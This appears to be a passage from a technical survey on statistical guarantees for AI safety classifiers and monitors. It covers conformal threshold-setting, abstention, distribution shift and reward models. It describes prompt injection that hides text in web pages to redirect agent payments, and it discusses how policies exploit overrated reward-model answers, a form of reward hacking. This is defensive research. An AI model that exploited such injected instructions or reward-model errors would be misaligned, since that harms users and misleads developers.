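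## Can a threshold be set so that the error rate is guaranteed?

A developer can set a safety classifier's threshold to keep its miss rate at or below a chosen limit, given enough harmful examples of the kind the classifier will encounter. This works even if the classifier's scores are useless, because a low enough threshold flags everything. Meeting the limit therefore doesn't show that a classifier is good, though a bad one has to block far more harmless requests to meet it.

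### Counting the next request as a miss

The tests in the previous section measured a classifier whose threshold was already set. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that uses such measurements to choose the threshold. The method generalises conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s.

Suppose a classifier flags every request that scores at or above its threshold. The developer scores a calibration set of n harmful examples that played no part in training. Starting from a high threshold, the developer lowers it, which can only reduce the number of misses, and stops as soon as

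(misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the highest acceptable miss rate. The threshold then stays frozen. With 999 harmful examples and α = 1%, the developer can accept 9 misses, because (9 + 1)/1,000 is exactly 1%.

The extra miss stands for the next harmful request, whose score is not yet known. If the developer knew that score, they could lower the threshold until the classifier missed at most 10 of all 1,000 requests. If the requests are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to hold any place in the ranking, so its chance of being missed would be at most 10 in 1,000. Because the developer doesn't know the new score, they count the new request as a miss in advance. The resulting threshold is never higher than the one based on all 1,000 scores, so the chance of missing the new request is still at most 1%.

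The argument holds for any classifier, provided that lowering the threshold never increases the error. This is true of misses but not of the share of wrong answers among those a system chooses to give, since a stricter threshold may remove more right answers than wrong ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that their procedure can fail almost completely for such quantities. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) proves guarantees for them when the chosen setting is stable, meaning roughly that it performs much like one chosen with the new example included.

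The method also needs a score with enough different values. The guardrails that Jawad and colleagues certify may have no usable score, so they search over written instructions instead of thresholds. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) used language models to score emails and got only 10 or 11 distinct values, which left few places to put a threshold. It calibrated on legitimate emails to limit false alarms. For Claude Sonnet 4, this reduced the false-alarm rate from 4.0% to 0.8% but raised the miss rate from 6.2% to 12.5%.

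### An average guarantee and a PAC-type one

The 1% limit applies to an average over the randomness of both the calibration data and the new example, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. If many developers each drew their own 999 examples and followed the same procedure, their true miss rates would average at most 1%, but some would exceed 1%. Angelopoulos and colleagues saw this spread when they calibrated a model that outlines polyps in medical images. With a limit of 10% and 1,000 calibration images, the model missed an average of 9.87% of polyp tissue over 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. Part of that spread comes from testing on only 781 images.

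A developer who wants confidence in one particular threshold can use a PAC-type rule, which compares α with the Clopper–Pearson upper limit from the previous section instead of with (misses + 1)/(n + 1). For 999 examples and δ = 5%, this rule allows only 4 misses. If the true miss rate were 1%, the chance of 4 or fewer misses would be about 3%, but the chance of 5 or fewer would be about 7%, which exceeds the 5% allowed.

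The table compares the two rules for a limit of 1%, assuming independent examples with no tied scores.

| | Conformal risk control | PAC-type rule, δ = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Misses allowed among 999 examples | 9 | 4 |
| Average true miss rate | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Chance that the true miss rate is above 1% | about 46% | about 3% |
| Fewest examples that can support the limit | 99 | 299 |

With conformal risk control, a developer's true miss rate is above the stated 1% limit almost half the time, though usually not by much (it is above 1.5% about 7% of the time). If the number of examples, n, is below 99, then 1/(n + 1) is above 1% even if there are no misses, so the procedure uses its most cautious setting and flags everything.

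Trying hundreds of thresholds on the same examples doesn't require the union bound, unlike choosing among many classifiers, because the thresholds are ordered. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) proves this using the one threshold where the true error reaches α. Any unsafe threshold is more permissive than this boundary, so it makes at least as many mistakes on the calibration set. An unsafe threshold can therefore pass only if the boundary would also pass, which happens with probability at most δ. Different sets of instructions for a guardrail have no such order, so Jawad and colleagues need a correction.

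### Rare groups inside an overall rate

Both rules limit only the overall miss rate, so the classifier can still get every request of a rare kind wrong, as with the overall error in the second section. A group that makes up a share p of the examples can have an error rate as high as α/p.

Rahman and colleagues study this problem in AI agents, which act through structured instructions called tool calls, such as an order to send an email with a given recipient and body. Text hidden in a web page can redirect a payment by changing the account number, while the same text might do no harm in the body of an email. *CORA* (2026) applies conformal risk control to agents that operate phones, and calibrates whole actions. Rahman and colleagues instead give each field of a tool call a role, such as "target" (a recipient or account), "credential" or "content". A field is violated if untrusted text changes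 it against the user's intent. Their detector scores how much more a field resembles the untrusted text than the user's request.

About 12% of fields were targets, so an overall limit of 1% would allow violations in up to about 8% of targets. On the InjecAgent benchmark, using one threshold for all fields kept the overall violation rate at 2.9%, within the 10% limit, but let through every attacked target field. Someone who sees only the overall rate must hold it to 0.12% to guarantee a rate of at most 1% for targets. This is true even if all the violations are in harmless fields, because the overall rate doesn't show where they occur.

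The remedy is to calibrate each role separately, which requires enough examples of each. Targets had 145 to 531 calibration fields per model, enough for a 1% limit on average. Credentials had at most 22 per model, so Rahman and colleagues pooled them with targets and commands. The guarantee then applies only to the pool as a whole. If credentials make up a tenth of the pool, a 1% limit on the pool allows violations in up to 10% of credentials. A PAC-type guarantee of 1% for credentials alone would require about 300 calibration fields, but all six models together produced about 91.

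They tested the method by replaying recorded runs of six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The costs were high.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed if flagged calls are rejected | Tasks completed if flagged fields return to trusted values | Harmless fields blocked or changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0% |
| One conformal threshold for everything | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
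| Fixed threshold, no guarantee | 2.1% | 27.2% | 32.3% | 6.6% |
| Conformal threshold for each role | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% | 30.6% |

Separate thresholds stopped every recorded attack, but they interfered with 30.6% of harmless fields, and rejecting flagged calls cut completed tasks from 35.1% to 9.9%. The fixed threshold stopped nearly as many attacks with about a fifth of the interference. It was less reliable on new attacks and models, where it kept target violations under 2% in 61% of conditions on average, compared with 100% for the separate thresholds. Separate thresholds set without the conformal calculation also reached 100%, so that advantage came from separating the roles. After recalibration on the new conditions, the conformal calculation raised compliance from 89.4% to 97.5%.

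These figures come from fixed recordings, so they don't show whether an agent would find another way to finish a task after being blocked. The guarantee also depends on the mix of attacked and clean fields, because the violation rate counts both. Between 85% and 94% of the target fields in the tests were attacked. If attacks were rare enough in ordinary use, a system could let them all through and still meet the limit, unless the developer calibrated it on attacked fields alone.

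### When the model is wrong too often

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, studies language models that answer only if a confidence score reaches a threshold and otherwise abstain. The aim is to keep the error rate among those answers below α, with a probability of at least 90% over the calibration data. Despite the title, this is a PAC-type guarantee with δ = 10%.

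Abstention has a minimum that no choice of threshold can avoid. Let μ be the error rate if the model always answers, and let p be the share of inputs it answers once the threshold is in place. Errors among its answers make up at most αp of all inputs, and the skipped inputs contain at most 1 − p. So μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), and rearranging gives

abstention rate ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

For instance, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 had an error rate of 24% when picking out names in news articles. To reach 10%, it must abstain on at least 15.6% of inputs. The 3-billion-parameter version had an error rate of 42% and must abstain on at least 35.6% to reach 10%. A developer can calculate this minimum from a modest labelled sample before trying to calibrate anything.

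Kotte tested 716 configurations, each combining one of six open-weight models, one of eight datasets, a confidence score and a target error rate between 5% and 20%. Because the error rate among the answers a model gives may not fall steadily as the threshold rises, Kotte tested thresholds from the strictest down and stopped at the first failure. This procedure can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one it reaches passes the test, which again happens with probability at most δ.

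The most successful of the three tests works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with one unit and bets on each calibration example that the error is below α. If the true error is α or more, these bets don't make money on average, so the chance of ever reaching ten units is at most 10%. A threshold passes if the gambler ends with at least ten. This test certified 80 configurations, compared with 51 for a test based on Hoeffding's inequality and 72 for one that also uses the variance of the errors.

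| Task | Average error | Minimum abstention for a 10% target | Configurations certified by the betting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting data into a fixed format (JSON) | 3% | 0% | 72 of 88 |
| Recognising names | 46% | 40% | 4 of 324 |
| Answering questions | 62% | 58% | 2 of 160 |
| Multiple-choice classification | 42% | 36% | 2 of 144 |

Across five random splits, only one of 409 certified configurations exceeded its target error rate on test data from the same datasets. But nearly all of them came from one easy task whose examples follow templates, as Kotte acknowledges. With the target relaxed to 40% error, the best test certified 28% of the configurations for name recognition, 13% for question answering and 19% for classification.

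The floor can't fully explain the failures on the other tasks, although Kotte attributes them mainly to it. A minimum abstention rate of 40% still allows answers to 60% of inputs. Answering that many would require a score that ranks right answers above wrong ones, and the scores were often poor at this. On the name-recognition datasets, two scores based on token probabilities ranked a random good output above a random bad one only 51% to 54% of the time, where 50% is chance. The best general-purpose score, the agreement among ten sampled answers, did so 65% to 72% of the time. With a score that carries no information, the only way to guarantee a target below μ is never to answer.

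### Thresholds that adapt

The calibration argument fails if new inputs come from a different distribution. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the method to such data, but no reweighting of examples can remove Kotte's floor. Adaptive conformal inference instead keeps adjusting the threshold in response to the system's errors, making it more cautious when errors are too frequent.

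Kotte compared fixed and adaptive thresholds under three kinds of change. To test "temporal shift", Kotte calibrated on the first 60% of each dataset and tested on the last 40%. The error rate exceeded its target in 15 of 25 configurations with the fixed threshold and in 1 of 25 with the adaptive one. Only one dataset is ordered by publication date, and the others are ordered by source document or subject, so this is partly a test of changing topics. In a second experiment, Kotte made high-error examples up to three times as common. Violations rose from 8% to 56% with the fixed threshold and stayed below 12% with the adaptive one.

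Moving to another dataset was much harder. Kotte calibrated on news articles and tested on social media or Wikipedia, or calibrated on trivia and tested on questions people had typed into Google. With a target error rate of 10%, the fixed threshold failed in 14 of 16 runs, and so did the adaptive one at all seven step sizes. In the runs that succeeded, the system abstained on nearly everything. The models' error rates on the new datasets were between 40% and 84%, so meeting the target would have required abstaining on at least a third of inputs, and in the worst case on 82%.

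The adaptive method may not have been tested fairly, because the rule Kotte prints moves the threshold in the wrong direction. The system answers whenever its score is at or above the threshold, but an error lowers the threshold and an abstention raises it, so errors make the system answer more and abstentions make it answer less. The transfer results look like what such a rule would produce. In eight of the 16 runs, the adaptive system abstained on 10% of inputs or fewer while getting 43% to 73% of its answers wrong, and in five others it abstained on at least 75%. The good results under temporal shift are hard to reconcile with the printed rule, but they come from what Kotte calls the original run, which may have used different code.

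Reversing the sign would not be enough to meet the target, because the rule counts an abstention as an error of zero. The rule therefore aims to keep errors at 10% of all inputs, including those the system does not answer. If the system answers half of the inputs, 20% of its answers can be wrong.

### When the guarantee is met by abstaining

*CORA* has a similar problem with its denominator. Its formula limits the share of proposed actions that are both harmful and executed, so a guard that executes nothing meets any limit. The paper describes a 1% limit as meaning that no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, but if the guard blocks half of the proposed actions, the harmful share of executed actions can reach 2%.

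Kotte also tested a monitor that answers only when its record so far is enough to certify a threshold. It had no violations in the 16 transfers because it abstained on every input. On easier tasks it did answer. For example, it answered 65% of the JSON inputs without errors. But it needs the correct answer even for inputs it skips, so somebody still has to label them.

Rahman and colleagues give an example in which a guarantee holds even though the detector fails. When they removed the attacker's exact wording from the text the detector reads, the detector ranked violated fields below clean ones more often than above them. Recalibration still kept target violations at 0.04%, but it blocked or changed 84% of harmless fields. For comparison, a classifier that ignores the content and flags 99% of requests at random has a miss rate of 1% and a false-alarm rate of 99%. A guaranteed miss rate is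 evidence of a useful classifier only if the false-alarm rate is well below that of random flagging at the same miss rate.

Whether heavy abstention is acceptable depends on what happens to the flagged items. If the system refuses them, the guarantee on misses holds, but harmless users have requests refused. If people review them, the reviewers' mistakes add to the classifier's. Suppose the classifier misses 1% of harmful requests and reviewers wrongly approve 5% of the harmful requests they see. The whole system then lets through about 6% of harmful requests. More false alarms may also make the reviewers less careful.

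Kotte suggests setting the error target at the cost of an abstention divided by the cost of an error. If a wrongly executed payment costs a thousand times as much as a review, any payment with more than a 0.1% chance of being wrong is worth reviewing. At that ratio, an agent that moves money might reasonably send a third of its actions to a person, but a chatbot that sent a third of its answers for review would have few users.

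## What can be guaranteed when deployment inputs follow a different distribution?

A classifier's error on a test sample bounds its error on new traffic only if there is a known bound on how much the new traffic differs from the sample. Nobody can measure that difference well for text. Some learning methods don't need such a bound because they abstain on unfamiliar inputs or reject a whole batch of them. So far, their guarantees are useful only for classifiers much simpler than the ones developers deploy.

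### Changed inputs and changed labels

Under covariate shift, the deployment distribution Q differs from the test sample's distribution P, but the correct label for each input stays the same. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a system trained before 2019 to find abnormal lung scans. It may miss signs of COVID-19 because its training data contained none, although the correct reading of each scan hasn't changed. A safety classifier has this problem when users start asking about a drug that didn't exist when the developer collected the sample. A reward model has it when training a model against it changes the answers it has to score.

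The correct labels can change too. If a developer rewrites the policy and the correct label changes for 2% of deployment requests, the error rate can rise by up to two percentage points even if users send the same requests as before. The developer can't detect this change from unlabelled traffic, because the requests look the same. The guarantees below assume that labels stay fixed, so a developer who changes the policy has to label examples again.

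### Carrying an error rate over

Let E be the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Covariate shift changes the probability of E but not which inputs it contains. The error is P(E) on the test distribution P and Q(E) on the deployment distribution Q.

The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of inputs. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no inputs in common. Since E is one of those sets,

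Q(E) ≤ P(E) + TV(P, Q)

If the error on the test distribution is at most 0.1% and the distance is 5%, the deployment error is at most 5.1%.

Another bound uses the density ratio. Suppose no input is more than R times as likely under Q as under P. Adding up the probabilities of all the inputs in E gives

Q(E) ≤ R · P(E)

With an error of 0.1% and R = 20, the deployment error is at most 2%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove both inequalities for the share of inputs that a classifier rejects, but the same proofs work for errors, and for miss rates if P and Q are distributions of harmful requests. A developer whose classifier caught all 3,000 harmful examples can therefore replace the 0.1% limit on its miss rate with a deployment limit of 5.1% or 2%, depending on the inequality used, at the same 95% confidence.

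The two bounds can be combined. Suppose harmful requests change as follows, with the mix within each kind staying the same.

| Kind of harmful request | Share of test distribution | Share of deployment | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 99.8% | 95% | 0.95 |
| Rare in the sample | 0.2% | 4% | 20 |
| New | 0% | 1% | no limit |

The total variation distance is 4.8%, so the first bound limits the deployment error to 0.1% + 4.8% = 4.9%. The second bound gives no limit, because the ratio of Q to P is not finite for the new requests. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) uses a measure that counts only the part of Q above k times P. For k = 20, that part is the new requests, which make up 1% of Q. The deployment error is therefore at most 20 × 0.1% + 1% = 3%. The classifier reaches this limit if it misses half of the rare requests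 and all of the new ones.

Nobody has such a table for text. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, point out that the number of samples needed to test whether two distributions are close grows exponentially with the number of features, even in simple cases. A developer could train a second classifier to distinguish test examples from deployment requests. If it succeeds, the distance is large. If it fails, the distance may still be large, because a better classifier might have succeeded. This method therefore gives only a lower limit on the distance, but the bound requires an upper limit.

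Older research on domain adaptation uses a distance between distributions that depends only on the sets on which two classifiers in H can disagree. Unlabelled samples of moderate size are enough to estimate this distance, but the known algorithms take exponential time even for linear rules. The resulting bound also includes a term λ, the smallest total error that any single classifier in H has on the two distributions. If labels have changed, λ is large, and no amount of unlabelled data is enough to estimate it.

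### Reweighting the sample

If the density ratio w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) is known for every input, the developer can estimate the deployment error from the old sample by importance weighting, which counts each mistake w(x) times and then averages over the sample. A mistake on an input that is 20 times more common in deployment counts 20 times, and the expected value of the average is exactly Q(E).

The average becomes unreliable when a few examples have large weights. A sample of 3,000 harmful requests from the distribution in the table would include about six of the rare kind. One mistake among those six would add 0.67 percentage points to the estimate. Even if the classifier got all six right, its error rate on that kind could be as high as 39% at 95% confidence, which would add 1.6 points to the deployment error.

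Reweighting can't account for the new requests because the data from P contains no examples of them. Kalai and Kanade call such regions "blind spots". The weighted average error leaves them out, so it can be zero even if the classifier misses every new request, and more data from P doesn't help. Kalai and Kanade note that abstention is unnecessary if the density ratio has an upper limit, since enough data will then cover every region.

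### Abstaining on single inputs

No classifier that must label every input can guarantee a low error on an arbitrary Q, because Q could consist entirely of one input that it gets wrong. In PQ learning, which Goldwasser and colleagues introduced, the classifier may abstain. The learner receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled examples from Q, and returns a classifier together with a set of inputs on which to use it. Unlike the adaptive thresholds in the previous section, it needs no labels from deployment. For every P, every Q and every target in H, the following must hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

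(share of P rejected) + (share of Q accepted and mislabelled) ≤ ε

Rejections are limited on P, even though the developer cares about deployment, because no learner can guarantee few rejections on Q. If all the inputs are new, it may have to reject them all. The rejection rate on Q is at most the rate on P plus the total variation distance between the two distributions. If the classifier rejects at most 1% of P and the distance is 5%, it rejects at most 6% of Q. Without the option to abstain, a classifier could get all of that additional 5% wrong. The developer can measure the rejection rate on Q without knowing the distance, because counting rejected requests takes no labels.

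A simple example shows why the learner needs unlabelled deployment data. Suppose each request has a numerical score, and the harmful requests are those in some unknown interval of scores. The labelled sample contains no harmful requests, so the interval must lie in a gap between two neighbouring scores in the sample. The learner counts how many of 10,000 unlabelled deployment requests fall in each gap. It abstains on the requests in any gap that contains more than 100 of them, and labels the rest harmless. Its mistakes can only be in the one gap that contains the interval, so it makes at most 100 mistakes on the 10,000 requests, or 1%. Without the deployment requests, it couldn't tell which gaps to abstain on.

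Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea to any class H of limited VC dimension. It assumes that H contains the target, and it works as follows:

1. Fit a classifier h that makes no mistakes on the labelled sample.
2. Search H for a rival that agrees with h on every labelled example and disagrees with h on as many as possible of the deployment inputs still accepted.
3. If the two disagree on more than a share ε of the deployment sample, reject every input on which they disagree and go back to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

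Each round removes more than a share ε of the deployment sample, so there are at most 1/ε rounds.

When the algorithm stops, h mislabels at most a share ε of the deployment sample. The target agrees with h on every labelled example and disagrees with it on exactly the deployment inputs that h mislabels. If those inputs made up more than a share ε of the sample, step 2 could have chosen the target as the rival, and the algorithm would have continued. This limit holds with certainty, even though the algorithm never finds out what the target is, and even if an attacker who knows h chose the deployment inputs. For future inputs from Q, the theorem limits the error to 2ε with high probability.

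The limit on rejections comes from a counting argument like the one in the first section. Rejectron never rejects a labelled example, because every rival agrees with h on all of them. The rejected set depends only on h and at most 1/ε rivals, so a finite class H allows at most |H|^(1/ε + 1) different rejected sets. With enough labelled examples, it is unlikely that any of these sets contains more than a fraction ε of P but none of the examples.

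### What abstention costs

Because so many rejected sets are possible, Rejectron needs much more data than ordinary learning. For the class of 2^20 detector combinations, a limit of 1% and δ = 0.05, ordinary learning took 1,686 labelled examples, while the same counting argument gives about 140,000 for Rejectron. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm needs both labelled and unlabelled samples that grow with 1/ε², as in agnostic learning, even though H contains a perfect classifier.

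If H contains no perfect classifier, the guarantee also has a limit that more data can't remove. Suppose the best classifier is wrong on a share η of inputs under both distributions. Then no algorithm can guarantee that the deployment error and the rejection rate on P are both below √(η/8), which is about 3.5% for η = 1%. Wrong labels on 1% of inputs can therefore matter more here than in an ordinary test, where they change the measured error by at most one percentage point.

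Kalai and Kanade get a better rate by giving each abstention a fixed cost and minimising the total. Their algorithm considers every classifier in H that fits the labelled sample, and chooses where to abstain so that the worst of them, taken as the truth, would cost as little as possible. If a mistake costs 1 and an abstention costs a, the expected cost per input is at most

a · TV(P, Q) + 2d log₂(3n)/n

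where d is the VC dimension and n is the size of each of the two samples. The twenty-detector class has a VC dimension of at most 20. With a million examples of each kind, a distance of 5%, and abstentions that cost a tenth as much as mistakes, the expected cost is at most 0.59 mistakes per 100 requests. For the same amount of data, Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem allows 9.6% mistakes and 4.8% rejections on P. However, Kalai and Kanade's bound is an average over samples, like the conformal guarantee in the previous section, and any single sample may do worse.

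Abstention can also affect some users much more than others. If the labelled sample contains no Swahili, the algorithm may reject most requests in Swahili, leaving those users with refusals or delays. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using PQ learning when a more representative sample would be a better solution, and cite face-analysis systems that did badly on faces with darker skin.

### Accepting or rejecting the whole batch

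Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan proposed a coarser arrangement, called testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning). The learner again receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled examples from Q, but it either rejects the deployment sample as a whole or accepts it and returns a classifier for all of Q. It must meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

- If it accepts, the classifier's error on Q is at most ε.
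- If Q equals P, it accepts.

The second condition prevents the learner from rejecting everything. If Q differs even slightly from P, though, the learner is free to reject.

Their main method computes the average of every product of up to k features over the deployment sample and checks whether each average is close to the corresponding average under P. If any average is too far off, the learner rejects. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial of degree k to the labelled data and uses the polynomial's sign as the label.

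This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so if the averages match, two polynomials that are close on P are also close on Q. The target isn't a polynomial, but for many simple classes it lies between two polynomials, one just above it and one just below. When those two are close on Q, the target is close to both.

The number of averages grows quickly with the degree, which is the maximum number of features multiplied together. The linear layer in the section on training data uses 8,192 features from a language model. Products of up to two of those features require about 34 million averages, and products of up to four require about 190 trillion. The degree has to rise as ε falls. When no linear rule is perfect and the training inputs follow a normal distribution, the running time for linear rules is roughly the number of features to the power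 1/ε².

Klivans and colleagues have a much faster method for normally distributed inputs when a perfect linear rule exists. The exponent in its running time grows only with log(1/ε). Part of the method is to estimate the rule so precisely that very few inputs have a label in doubt, and then check that few deployment inputs are among them.

For some classes, certifying performance under shift, known as testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning), is much harder than ordinary learning. Monotone rules, in which adding a feature can turn a flag on but never off, are one example. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, ordinary learning takes time 2^√d for d features, while TDS learning takes 2^d. For 100 features, that is about a thousand steps compared with 10^30.

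### Two models that turn out to be equivalent

Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that any TDS learner that works for every training distribution can be turned into a PQ learner. This had been an open question, and PQ learning seems harder because it decides input by input. The converse is easy, because a PQ learner can do TDS learning by accepting the whole deployment sample whenever it would reject few of the inputs in it.

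If the TDS learner accepts, its classifier is good on all of Q, so no inputs need to be rejected. If the learner rejects, it has detected a difference between two samples of m inputs. If we replace the inputs of one sample with those of the other, one at a time, at least one replacement must change the learner's chance of accepting by at least about 1/m of the total change. The learner can therefore be used to guess, slightly better than chance, which distribution a single input came from.

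The algorithm combines many such weak guesses to divide the inputs into regions. In regions where the TDS learner accepts, the algorithm uses the learner's classifier. It abstains in regions that contain almost only deployment inputs. In regions with almost no deployment inputs, it can give any label, because mistakes there add little to the error on deployment inputs.

This takes polynomial time, but the polynomial is large. The algorithm sends each input through a network of decisions with at least m² ln(1/ε) layers. For m = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, that is about 4.6 million layers, and many of the decisions involve running the TDS learner again.

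Earlier work had shown that PQ learning of linear rules, without assumptions about P, is at least as hard as efficiently learning rules of the form "(a and b) or (c and d) or …", a famous unsolved problem. Because of the equivalence, the same is true of TDS learning. The fast algorithms assume that inputs are normally distributed, and a fast algorithm that made no assumption about P would also solve this problem.

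*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) had already used such assumptions to make both models more practical. Previous PQ algorithms took exponential time even for linear rules on normally distributed inputs, and TDS algorithms could reject a deployment sample whose distance from P was far below ε. The paper's algorithms search for a polynomial whose average square is much larger on the deployment inputs than on P, then remove the inputs where the square is largest, since almost all of those are outliers. Its TDS learners tolerate a distance of about ε. But when no linear rule is perfect, the running time of its PQ learner is roughly the number of features raised to the power 1/ε⁴, which is about 10,000 for ε = 0.1.

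Another way to avoid the hardness result is to let the learner request labels for inputs it chooses. Klivans and colleagues give an efficient PQ learner of this kind for linear rules, with no assumptions about either distribution. For a safety classifier, people would have to label the chosen inputs, but if these are arbitrary points in a language model's feature space, there may be no corresponding text to label.

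### Large classifiers

None of these papers on PQ and TDS learning reports a test on a safety classifier of the size now in use. Goldwasser and colleagues tested their approach on images of handwritten letters, using a random forest and a small four-layer neural network. The labelled sample had 56,000 images of eight lowercase letters. Half of the new images were capitals in one test and near-copies of a few images that the classifier got wrong in the other.

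The experiments used a simplified method that lacks the full guarantee. It trains a model to distinguish new images from old ones and rejects those that are clearly new. It achieved low error while rejecting few ordinary lowercase letters. SelectiveNet, an existing method that decides when to abstain without using the new images, did well on the capitals but failed on the copies. This supports the argument that unlabelled deployment data are necessary, but small images are very different from text.

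Rejectron itself would have a more basic problem with large networks, which can fit any labelling of their training sample, as the section on training data explained. Such a network could agree with h on every labelled example and disagree with h on every new input. Rejectron would choose this network as the rival in the first round and reject all the new inputs. Ordinary training might fail to find such a rival in practice, but the guarantee requires an exact search and so would not apply. Kalai and Kanade note that neural networks have been useful substitutes for exact search in similar methods, though without theoretical guarantees.

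A smaller class, such as Zhu and colleagues' compressed updates, would help. Each update consists of 3,984 numbers with five possible values each. If a developer used only such updates, and one of them were perfect, the counting argument would limit rejections on P to 5% with about 2.7 million labelled examples, a large but not absurd number. The developer would still need to find the best rival among 5^3984 updates, and nobody knows how to do that exactly.

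### A certificate that language models did not get

In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) use importance weighting instead of a search for rivals, and they test their method on language models. They also require the system to answer at least a set share of deployment questions, so that it cannot succeed by abstaining on nearly all of them. At most a set share of its answers may be wrong. Their procedure either certifies a confidence threshold that meets both requirements or refuses to certify any.

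Because the density ratio is unknown, the procedure divides the inputs into groups in advance and assumes that the ratio is constant within each group. It can then estimate each ratio from the group's share of each of the two samples. Some assumption like this is unavoidable. Liu and colleagues prove that if only an upper limit on the ratio is known, then for every sample size there are cases where the requirements can be met by a margin, yet any valid procedure refuses at least half the time.

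Even with the assumption, estimating the weights takes a lot of data. In 1,024 simulated settings, the procedure issued certificates in 583 when given the true weights and in only 8 when it had to estimate them. No certificate was wrong. In one setting, certifying every time took 16,384 examples with the true weights and about a million with estimated ones, although the two versions also differed in other ways.

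The test on real data used one shift, from SQuAD's questions about Wikipedia articles to NewsQA's questions about news stories. The system was calibrated on SQuAD and had to answer at least 60% of the NewsQA questions, with at most 10% of its answers wrong. The procedure did not certify the system in any of the 1,000 runs with Llama-3-8B or the 1,000 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These runs repeat a single experiment with two models, so they don't show how often systems can be certified in real settings generally. The task was also question answering rather than harm detection.

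The refusals were probably correct. Liu and colleagues later used the NewsQA labels to estimate how many questions each model could answer at various error rates.

| Model | Answerable with 10% of answers wrong | Answerable with 20% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | below 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 21% | 53% |

The stronger model performed better but did not reach 60%, and more data would not have changed that. A simpler method that used the estimated weights without allowing for statistical error approved Llama-3-8B in 99.9% of runs, and about 28% of the approved answers were wrong.

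## Does an accurate reward model stay accurate once a policy is optimised against it?

A reward model can order 99.8% of random pairs of answers correctly and still be wrong about most of the answers a language model gives after training against it. Training favours answers with high scores, and some answers score highly only because the reward model overrates them. Several theorems bound the resulting loss by the reward model's error times a factor called coverage, which grows as the language model's answers move away from the reward model's training data. After heavy training, this factor is so large that the bounds no longer guarantee anything useful.

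Researchers call the language model in training the "policy", which has nothing to do with written policies about harm.

### One overrated answer in a thousand

Suppose 0.1% of a language model's answers are worse than all the rest, but the reward model ranks them above the rest and orders all other pairs correctly. A random pair contains exactly one of these overrated answers with probability 2 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.2%, so the reward model's accuracy is about 99.8%. A test on 1,000 random pairs would find about two mistakes.

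The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which the language model generates N answers and the system returns the highest-scoring one. In this example, the system returns an overrated answer whenever at least one of the N is overrated, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^N.

| Answers generated (N) | Chance of returning an overrated answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
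| 16 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% |

Whether the reward model overrates or underrates answers matters as much as how many mistakes it makes. If it instead ranked the best 0.1% of answers below all the others, its accuracy on random pairs would also be 99.8%, but best-of-N would just miss those answers and return the best of the rest.

Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, because it makes high-scoring answers more probable. Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed in 2022 that as a policy trains against a learned reward, the true reward first rises and then falls. The reward model's mistakes help determine how the distribution of answers changes, so the density ratio tends to be highest where the model overrates answers. In the previous section, the changes came from users or events and might not have affected the inputs that the classifier got wrong.

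### Error times coverage

Let e be the learned score of an answer minus its true reward, and let w be the answer's density ratio under the policy relative to the reward model's training data. As with importance weighting in the previous section, the average of e over the policy's answers equals the average of w·e over the training data. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is therefore at most

√(average of w²) × √(average of e²)

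with both averages over the training data. The first factor is the coverage coefficient, C. It equals 1 if the policy's answers have the same distribution as the data, and it is infinite if the policy gives answers that could never appear there. (The name is confusing, since a high coefficient means poor coverage.) The second factor is the reward model's root-mean-square error.

If the policy in the example gives only overrated answers, w is 1,000 on 0.1% of the data and zero elsewhere, so C is √1,000, or about 31.6. If the reward model scores those answers 1 instead of 0 and makes no other mistakes, its root-mean-square error is √0.001, or about 0.032. The product is 1, which is exactly how much the reward model overrates this policy.

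The same inequality limits a policy's regret, which is the true reward it loses compared with the best policy. If training finds the policy with the highest learned reward, then the best policy can beat it only if the reward model underrates the best policy, overrates the trained one, or both. So

regret ≤ (C of the best policy + C of the trained policy) × root-mean-square error

The developer can reduce the error by collecting more data, but the C of the trained policy depends on what the training finds.

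### How much data a small error takes

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a PAC guarantee for the error. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features, such as the outputs of a frozen language model's last layer, and that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula. The developer fits the weights by maximum likelihood, the training method from the first section. If the comparisons involve every feature, then with probability at least 1 − δ the root-mean-square error in score differences, over the n compared pairs, is at most

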